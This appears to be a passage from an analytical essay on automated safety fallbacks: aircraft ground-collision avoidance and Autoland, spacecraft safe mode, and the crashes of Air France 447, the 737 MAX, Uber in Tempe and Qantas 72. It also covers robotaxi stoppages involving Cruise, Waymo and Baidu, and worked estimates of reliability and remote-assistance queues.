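Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system predicts the jet's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, writes in *Auto GCAS* that pilots can override the system.

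Shapiro lists three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The manoeuvre must not make the jet lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last among the requirements because a sudden climb in close formation could itself cause a collision, and because pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The second requirement, to avoid interrupting pilots, is also why the system waits until the last moment to act.

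An example with invented numbers shows how late that is. A jet is diving at 45 degrees at 200 m/s and needs one second to roll upright, during which it loses 141 metres. It then pulls up at 5 g, of which roughly 1 g offsets gravity and 4 g bends its path upwards. The path has a radius of 200² ÷ 39.2, or about 1,020 metres, so the jet loses another 299 metres before it is level. It therefore has to start recovering at least 440 metres above the ground. A system that acted at 800 metres would have more margin for map errors, but it would also interrupt a pilot who was diving at a target and meant to pull out at 600.

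In May 2016, a student pilot on an F-16 training flight lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and pulled up. At first the instructor did not know whether the student or the system had recovered the jet, and they found out from the cockpit video. In Lockheed Martin's account of what appears to be the same flight, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

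The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* and its overview, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, give different totals for such saves.

| Source | Date of the count | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | May 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, on the congressional report | Undated | 10 | 11 |
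| Air Force Research Laboratory, overview | Undated, 2019 or later | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | Undated | 12 | 13 |

The counts are compatible if they come from one running tally at different times. Lockheed Martin's count would then be the latest, although the same text still describes the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a plan. The extra pilot in the last three rows was presumably in a two-seater.

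Each save is fairly strong evidence on its own, because an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died without it. But the twelve saves could have come from twelve emergencies or from twenty, so they can neither confirm nor refute the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The tests give a better idea of reliability. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those were independent and representative, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% at 95% confidence. The recoveries may not represent a fleet with ageing sensors or flights over incorrectly mapped terrain.

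Needless recoveries are also missing from the service records. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a test squadron was still testing fixes in 2016 for problems found in the field. The system therefore had some faults in service, but their nature is unclear.

Flying hours were also missing from a study reviewed before the system came into service. The Air Force had halted the programme in the 1990s because of an analysis of accident data. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003, he found that the study he had received "did not have denominators". He obtained the flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Evaluating the saves likewise requires crash rates per flying hour before and after installation and a list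 of every crash the system failed to prevent.

### An automatic landing in Colorado

Auto GCAS pulls an aircraft up in seconds, but a light aircraft whose pilot is unconscious still has to land. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in May 2020, can start automatically or when anyone on board presses a button. It selects an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands.

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks. The operator said in a statement in King Air Magazine that Autoland engaged automatically because the cabin altitude had exceeded safe levels. The system headed for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, announced "pilot incapacitation" by radio and landed safely. Garmin said this was Autoland's first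 use in an emergency (ABC News, 2025).

The pilots were not incapacitated. The operator told the aviation site AvBrief that the pilots had chosen to let the system land the aircraft (*Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over*). The pilots' association AOPA reported that nobody received medical treatment afterwards. The radio message was wrong, but the assumption behind it is reasonable. Without oxygen at that height, a pilot can become confused and pass out within minutes, and a system that waited for proof of this might start too late. If the pilots are well, they can still watch the approach.

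The landing is good evidence that Autoland can fly an aircraft to an airport in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that Autoland would work in the situation it is meant for, with a frightened passenger and nobody who could step in if the approach went wrong. One success in one attempt is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of only 5%, so the evidence for Autoland's reliability still comes mainly from tests.

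The record is more informative about spurious trips. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, and only one activation outside testing had been recorded. If, for illustration, each aircraft flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would fly 500,000 hours a year. Even one spurious trip per 100,000 hours would produce about five a year. The absence of spurious trips from the record is encouraging if operators report them, but estimating the rate requires the actual flying hours, and the fleet was much smaller in the early years.

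### Spacecraft that wait for instructions

A spacecraft far from Earth has to protect itself before anyone on the ground knows that something is wrong. It does this by entering safe mode, in which it switches off non-essential equipment and turns to a position that keeps it powered, at a stable temperature and able to receive commands. It then waits for people to find the problem.

Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, analysed a database of 240 such events on 21 spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which launched in 1989. One of their models for the time between events is a Weibull distribution, in which the probability of getting through a time *t* without a new event is

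*R*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* ÷ θ)^β)

Here θ sets the time scale and β describes how the risk changes with time since the previous event. If β is 1, the risk is the same every day. If β is below 1, the risk is highest just after the previous event and then declines, which might happen when engineers have not fully fixed the cause.

Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), an online introduction to the subject, gives a 60% chance of entering safe mode within 200 days. With β set to 1 for simplicity, θ is about 218 days and the chance within a year is 81%. Safe mode is therefore fairly common for a single spacecraft, whereas a fighter pilot may never need Auto GCAS.

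Safe mode also blocks about 4% of normal spacecraft operations, or roughly two weeks a year, according to *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020). Much of the delay comes from relying on a distant ground team, which may not learn of the event until the next scheduled contact and then has to investigate, prepare a correction and wait for the command to arrive. The same paper estimates that on-board diagnosis and planning could reduce the impact of about half of these events.

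An outage is especially awkward for a spacecraft with electric engines, whose thrust is so weak that they may have to run for months. If safe mode stops them, the spacecraft drifts off its planned course. Mission designers therefore plan routes that allow for outages. For this purpose, *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) still uses the distributions that Imken and colleagues fitted to past missions. This is possible because the spacecraft record includes the time between events, which the other records mostly lack.

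The fit still depends on strong assumptions. Pujari and colleagues treat events as independent and exclude cases in which one safe-mode event leads to another, which they concede may not be realistic. Recovery times were missing for some events and partly subjective for others. They also pooled spacecraft with different designs and destinations into one small sample, and splitting it by type leaves very few events in some groups.

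The database contains only entries into safe mode, so a spacecraft lost before entering safe mode does not count as a failed recovery. Pujari and colleagues sort the causes into environment, hardware, software, operations and unknown, but these categories do not show whether safe mode was needed. A software error that was about to drain the battery and one that made the monitor raise a false alarm would both be recorded as software.

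## Accident investigations where control passed to people

A count of safe-mode events shows how often spacecraft needed help but gives little detail about each one. Accident investigators reconstruct a single event, sometimes to a fraction of a second. In each case below, an automated system went wrong, and the people in charge of it had to notice and correct the problem.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed.

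A wing stalls, losing lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. An A330's flight computers normally prevent this, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the measured speed suddenly dropped, the computers switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the aircraft can stall and the pilots get only a warning. The autopilot disconnected at the same moment, so the pilots had to start flying by hand just as they lost the stall protection.

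The times in this table come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Alternate law begins; the displayed speed falls from about 275 knots to 60 | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The nose continues to rise | The other copilot notices that they have lost the speeds |
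| 31 s | The speed on the left display is correct again | The pilot has made some nose-down inputs, but the aircraft is still climbing |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously | The pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 97 s | The stall warning stops; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The captain returns |
| About 130 s | The stall warning starts again | The pilot has just lowered the nose |
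| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea | |

The stall warning went silent because of a rule meant to prevent false alarms. The sensors that measure the angle of the airflow need enough air moving past them, so the computers ignore them when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. By then the wings were meeting the air at more than 40 degrees, and the probes measured hardly any speed. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, which could have made the move seem like a mistake. However, the BEA linked two of the warning's ten returns to a pull on the stick.

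The pilots had no direct display of the angle of the airflow, which determines whether an aircraft stalls. They had the flight director, a pair of crossed bars that show how to hold a chosen flight path. These bars vanished and reappeared several times. In the BEA's reconstruction, they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute for ten seconds, and for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute during nearly all of the first long stall warning. The crew never switched the bars off, although the procedure for unreliable speeds requires it.

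It was also unclear at times who was flying. Each copilot had his own sidestick. Shortly before the captain returned, the second copilot took priority for his stick, and the first took it back almost at once. Neither announced it. Later both moved their sticks at the same time.

### Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The pilots of Air France 447 knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but most Boeing 737 MAX pilots had never heard of a function that could move the tail while they flew by hand. This function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), lowers the plane's nose when it appears too high. According to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019), Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle of the airflow.

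On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a Boeing 737 MAX to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that mechanics had just installed. The plane's MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the horizontal tail. They completed the flight, but their entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody repaired the fault, according to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator.

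The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610. The control column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to lower the nose. The captain raised it with a switch on his control wheel, and a few seconds later MCAS lowered it again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. No cockpit message mentioned MCAS, and Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that the pilots had never been told how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned.

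On 10 March 2019, a false angle reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew used the cut-out switches, as Boeing had by then instructed. This stopped MCAS but left the nose too low, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the pilots from turning the manual trim wheel. They switched the trim motor back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died.

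Boeing had treated the pilot as the backup for a faulty MCAS. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the company had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Drivers in simulators often respond within four seconds, but they hear a takeover request and have an obvious hazard in front of them. The Lion Air pilots had to work out from several simultaneous alarms that a hidden function was operating.

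After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it operates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the control column. The first change makes MCAS fail-silent when one sensor is wrong, which is enough because the aircraft can fly without it.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was approaching an intersection in Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software tracked her for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian.

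| Time before impact | What the software took her for | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle outside the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle, outside the car's path | Nothing |
| 2.6 s | A bicycle outside the car's path | Nothing |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | A bicycle fully in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
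| 0.2 s | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or travelling along its own lane.

Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms. That worry had some basis, since other drivers had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the NTSB does not state how many of those collisions followed needless braking. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

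After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision while braking at no more than 7 m/s² and increasing the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Otherwise, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that if the car had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, with full force immediately, it would have reached the same spot at about 18 mph instead of 39. Removing the pause but keeping the limit on how fast braking could increase would have reduced the speed only to about 35 mph.

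The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a moving dummy.

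Only the operator could then have prevented the collision. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to avoid her. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck and killed the pedestrian.

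### Qantas 72

Nearly eight months before the Air France accident, another A330 also received false data in cruise, and its crew landed it. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of wrong readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of messages, including false stall and overspeed warnings. The captain flew by hand, and about two minutes later the aircraft abruptly pitched down.

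The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the Qantas dive to how the flight computers checked their data. The computers compared the angle-of-attack readings and, when one jumped, used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second jump was present just as this period ended, it could pass the check. The computers then acted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. The pilots of Air France 447 had lost this stall protection when they needed it.

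The captain pulled back on his stick. This had no effect at first, but the aircraft responded within about two seconds and levelled off after losing 650 feet. A smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted and landed at Learmonth, an airfield in Western Australia. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. Many were hurt because the dive threw them against the ceiling.

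### Warning, time, control and practice

| | Warning | Time | Who was in control | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Many messages at once; the stall warning stopped during the stall | 46 seconds from disconnection to the continuous stall warning | Two pilots, at times both moving their sticks | One recent simulator exercise each on unreliable speed |
| 737 MAX | Stall and speed warnings, none of which named MCAS | Minutes in all, but only seconds to counter each activation | Pilots and MCAS moved the tail in turn | None with MCAS failures on Lion Air 610; written instructions on Ethiopian 302 |
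| Tempe | One alert, 0.2 seconds before impact | Two to four seconds, for someone watching the road | The software, with the operator as fallback | 73 earlier trips on the same route |
| Qantas 72 | Many messages, several of them false, and none that announced the dive | Two minutes before the dive, about two seconds to regain control | The captain, until the computers overrode him | A captain who had earlier flown fighters for the US Navy |

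Qantas 72 survived even though its crew had very poor warnings. Its captain was already flying by hand when the dive began, which probably helped, and so did his experience. The fault was also easier to survive, because the false command ended by itself after a moment and the aircraft was seven miles up.

A pilot whose aircraft suddenly dives will pull up, and here that was the right response. On Air France 447, pulling up also felt natural, but it caused the stall. The Lion Air captain was right to raise the nose, but this only reversed the latest activation of MCAS. To prevent the next one, he had to use a pair of switches that nothing in the cockpit directed him to. A takeover is much safer when the natural reaction is the right one, and designers can check this in a simulator.

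The Tempe operator had driven the route many times without incident, and she may have learned from this mainly that she didn't need to watch. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Bainbridge had warned of much the same problem in process plants.

### Human error or design error

The strongest evidence against the Air France pilots is the BEA's simulation of how the aircraft would have moved if the pilot had not touched his stick after the autopilot disconnected. It would have rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and height would have changed little. The pilot's inputs, rather than the turbulence, caused the climb that led to the stall.

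Evidence from other flights favours the pilots, because trained crews generally did not give the response that the design depended on for safety. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. None of the crews appears to have carried out the procedure for this fault, and four did not recognise the fault. Reports from 17 such events, two of them also among the 13, show that many crews heard the stall warning and tended to dismiss it as inconsistent.

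Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and most crews held their attitude or descended a little. Failing to follow the procedure was therefore normal and survivable, so it can't be what set Air France 447 apart. The sustained climb can explain the difference, although a TAM flight in November 2003 came close to doing the same. Both of its pilots pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go, but they pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded. I think the pilot's error better explains why Air France 447 stalled, and the design is a large part of why nobody in the cockpit understood that it had.

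Official bodies disagreed openly about the 737 MAX. In its comments on the Ethiopian investigators' final report, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but objected that the report included too little about the crew. The NTSB argued that pilots who followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. The Indonesian report on Lion Air 610 spread responsibility more widely. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors and summarises the report as finding that Boeing was the catalyst but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

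The NTSB is partly right, since the Lion Air crew of 28 October did recover. But of the three crews known to have faced the fault in service, only that one recovered, which is a terrible record for a backup. The two crashes involved the same design but different airlines and crews, and the pilots in the second had received instructions.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely watched the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

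The order of that list does not follow from the evidence. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's emergency braking, had it been on, would probably have prevented the collision. An investigation can support both claims without showing that one cause was bigger than the other. For prevention, how likely each cause is to recur matters more. A company can dismiss an inattentive operator, but the next one will face the same dull task. Emergency braking that stays on protects every later trip.

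### Knowing how it ended

Readers of an accident report know the outcome from the first page, which affects how they judge the evidence. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who read accounts of historical events judged an outcome more likely if they had been told it occurred. The copilots had reason to doubt their instruments, because they had just heard two brief stall warnings, watched their speed readings collapse and received a list of fault messages. To a reader who knows that the aircraft was stalling, however, a stall warning that sounds for 54 seconds seems impossible to misread.

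The BEA's human factors group guarded against this well by asking whether a different crew in the same position would probably have reacted in the same way. If so, replacing or blaming the crew will not prevent the next accident. The other flights with blocked probes gave the group some evidence for an answer.

Hindsight can also make designers' choices look worse than they were. Silencing a stall warning below 60 knots looks absurd after Air France 447, but an engineer who had never imagined an airliner in that condition was preventing false alarms. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable from a technical perspective in an experimental car. It objected that Uber's system also would not brake just to soften a crash, and that there were no other layers of protection. That criticism depends less on hindsight, because Uber could have made it before the accident.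 Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalking pedestrians, but its software had no provision for them.

Hindsight also makes repairs look more effective. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is plausible, since the radar had detected the woman earlier than that. But Uber's engineers knew which accident the software had to prevent. A fairer test would use pedestrians and objects the engineers had not seen.

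### Accidents without a denominator

Investigators step in when something has gone badly wrong, so their reports include few cases in which a person prevented an accident. Suppose, hypothetically, that an automated system hands control to people 100,000 times and they fail 10 times. Ten accident reports would each describe a human failure, although people succeeded 99.99% of the time. If designers then replaced the person with an automatic stop that failed 50 times in 100,000, human error would disappear from the reports, but there would be five times as many accidents.

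The BEA's 13 comparison flights partly fill this gap. None crashed, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of up to about 21% per event. Including Air France 447 gives a rate of one crash in 14, which is probably much too high because the loss of an airliner is always recorded, while less serious events can be missed. The BEA left out several known events for lack of information, and crews may not have reported others.

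Uber's cars had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times, but that count can't be used to estimate how well operators worked as a fallback, because most of those trips presumably involved no pedestrian in the car's path. The estimate would need the number of times the software failed to respond to a hazard and the operator had to respond instead.

Of the four cases, Qantas 72 has the best data for estimating how often the failure occurs. The Australian investigators knew of no other dive caused by this flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. That is good evidence that the flaw rarely caused dives, but it does not show how often crews would recover from one, because only one crew has had to do so.

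## Robotaxi incidents where stopping created the hazard

When a driverless taxi's software can't continue, there is no pilot or test driver on board to take over, so the car has to stop, pull over or request remote help. In San Francisco, one car pulled over instead of staying where it was, as it should have, and two years later many others in the city failed to move when they needed to.

### A pullover with a person under the car

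At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was approaching in that lane. It ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash and filed the resulting report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the times given in that report with those in a parallel report by Cruise's lawyers.

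| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
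| Within 5 s | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The pullover was one of the car's standard responses. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company designed its cars to reduce danger and disruption after a collision, in many cases by moving out of traffic. After a frontal impact like this one, however, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

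The software determined where the impact was from the last place it had tracked an object. But the woman was lying so close to the car that its lidars could detect only her raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which its rules required the car to pull over.

A second error sent the car forward. It was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the wrong diagnosis.

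Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The software misjudged where the woman was, and the car pulled over as designed for a side impact, although none had happened. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person.

The car stopped again because the woman's legs held back a rear wheel, and the software mistook the mismatch with the other wheels for a fault that kept the car from driving properly. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

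Exponent also concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact, because the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point.

### Waiting for a person after a collision

Koopman argues that a car that has just hit something should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. Exponent similarly wrote that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's staff needed only about five seconds to connect. The formula for the risk of a stopped car also supports waiting, because a few more seconds in a city lane add very little risk, while driving off with someone underneath is almost certain to injure them further.

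Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars move quickly. If so, the effort to fix that fallback contributed to a worse one.

The UN rules of June 2026 require a self-check after a collision. That check might not have helped here, because Exponent found nothing broken for it to detect, and the car needed to locate the person.

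Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless systems and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance would be about 39% if the true rate were one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one per 100 million. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, although a single event is too little evidence to establish the rate.

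Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Its engineers knew which accident they had to prevent, as Uber's did when they revised their software after the Tempe crash.

### Cars waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to the Cyprus Mail, Waymo robotaxis stood at intersections with hazard lights on. Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later.

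Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request advice from a person at a distance, which is called remote assistance. The person answers a question or suggests a path, while the car still steers and brakes itself. In remote driving, the person does the steering and braking.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that they may cross, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some replies came late enough to add to the congestion.

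In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. If these cars made all the crossings, they averaged about eight dark signals each. Waymo also wrote that after a car asks for confirmation, it waits until someone answers, which usually happens promptly.

On an ordinary day, it is reasonable for a single car to wait when it is unsure whether a junction is safe to enter, since this delays it by only a few seconds. A blackout makes many cars uncertain at once, and they all depend on the same staff. This is a common-cause failure, even though each car and employee may be working normally.

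### How a queue of questions grows

The number of remote staff who are busy at any moment depends on three quantities:

people busy = cars × questions per car per hour × minutes per answer ÷ 60

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars each send one question an hour, and each answer takes a person 30 seconds. Answering them all would keep 800 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 60, or about 7, people busy. If a blackout makes each car send a question every 3 minutes, or 20 an hour, answering them would take about 133 people.

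Seven people would not be enough even on a normal day, because questions arrive in random bunches. A standard formula from telephone engineering, which assumes random arrivals and answers of varying length, gives an average wait of 78 seconds with seven people and less than two seconds with ten. Ten people on duty would therefore seem to be ample.

When the blackout begins, those ten can give only 20 answers a minute. Each answer lets one car drive for 2.5 minutes before its next question, so only about 50 cars are moving at any time. Another 10 are getting an answer, and the remaining 740 are waiting. At 20 answers a minute, a car waits 37 minutes for its turn.

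| Remote staff | Answers per minute | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 740 | 37 minutes |
| 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 200 | 500 | 200 | 1 minute |
| 133 | 266 | 665 | 2 | Less than a second |

The table illustrates how a fleet can go from almost no waiting to near standstill without any car or employee making a mistake. It doesn't account for random bunching, so some cars would still have to wait with 133 people. It also isn't a reconstruction of the San Francisco blackout, in which the 829 cars may not all have been in the area at the same time.

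Employing 133 people for a blackout that may happen once in several years is expensive. The cars could instead ask fewer questions. If each car asked once every 15 minutes, about 27 people would be busy. An operator could also confirm once that a whole district had lost power, which would answer the question for every car there.

The order in which people answer the cars' requests also matters. If ten people take about 30 seconds per request, one of them becomes free every 3 seconds on average. In a queue without priorities, a car that has just hit something might wait 37 minutes behind 740 others with a person trapped underneath. If the system puts collisions first, that car would get help within seconds, and Koopman's advice to wait for a person after a collision would still work in a blackout.

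### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu halted in Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lanes of a ring road, where passengers can't simply get out and walk away.

The number of cars suggests a shared cause but does not identify it. Faulty software, a network failure or a backlog of questions to remote staff could each stop a hundred cars, and each would need a different fix. More remote staff would help only with the backlog. After a network failure, cars with working sensors and steering should at least be able to reach the edge of the road. If the main driving software failed, every car would need a separate backup controller to do this.

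In San Francisco on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars sat in gridlock, some until their batteries ran out. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also mentions traffic disruption involving Waymo cars during the city's fireworks that day.

A car in gridlock may have nowhere to pull over, so standing still can be its best option. But as with a stopped insulin pump, this is acceptable only for a limited time. An electric robotaxi's computers, sensors and air conditioning use power even when the car isn't moving. Once the battery is empty, the car can't move even if the traffic clears, and someone has to tow it.

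In a hypothetical example, a stationary car that uses 2 kilowatts and has 10 kilowatt-hours left can stand for five hours before its battery is empty. If it needs 4 kilowatt-hours to reach a charger, it can wait only three hours. A fallback that includes waiting should therefore track the remaining energy and call for help well before that time runs out. Switching off the air conditioning in an empty car would gain some time.

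### When the remote link drops

If the radio link fails, a car can't get an answer from remote staff, however many are on duty. The car can usually keep driving within its operational design domain, since the automation steers and brakes on its own. The link matters more when the car has called for help because it has reached the limits of that domain.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a preprint from May 2026, uses the example of a car that can't handle roadworks and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automation is in conditions it wasn't designed for. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that a following vehicle runs into it.

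A second mobile network makes this less likely but can't rule it out. According to the preprint, a sufficiently reliable link is almost impossible to guarantee because the manufacturer doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them.

It proposes allowing remote operation only where the car can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built solely for that purpose. The quality of the link would then affect how often the car has to stop, but not how safe it is. ISO 23793-1 instead treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system. A separate system makes sense in roadworks, because the main system has already reached its limits there.

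A car that can stop safely in roadworks may still need a remote operator to get through them, because stopping requires less than driving through. The backup has to find free space and avoid people, while the operator may also have to interpret temporary signs or a worker's hand signals. However, the rule would exclude some places where remote help would be useful, such as a narrow diversion with fast traffic and nowhere to stop.

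Braking in a straight line is a poor substitute. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its link on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, braking in a straight line can be unsafe. British guidance for remotely operated vehicles, BSI Flex 1886, also states that a straight stop is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. It calls for the vehicle to be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself when the link fails.

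Other researchers want the operator to keep a free corridor in front of the car, long enough for it to stop if the link drops. For example, a car that detects the loss after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² (illustrative figures) needs a corridor about 7 metres long at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and about 22 metres long at 10 m/s. The corridor protects people and objects ahead, provided that nobody steps into it, but it does not prevent a vehicle behind from hitting the car.

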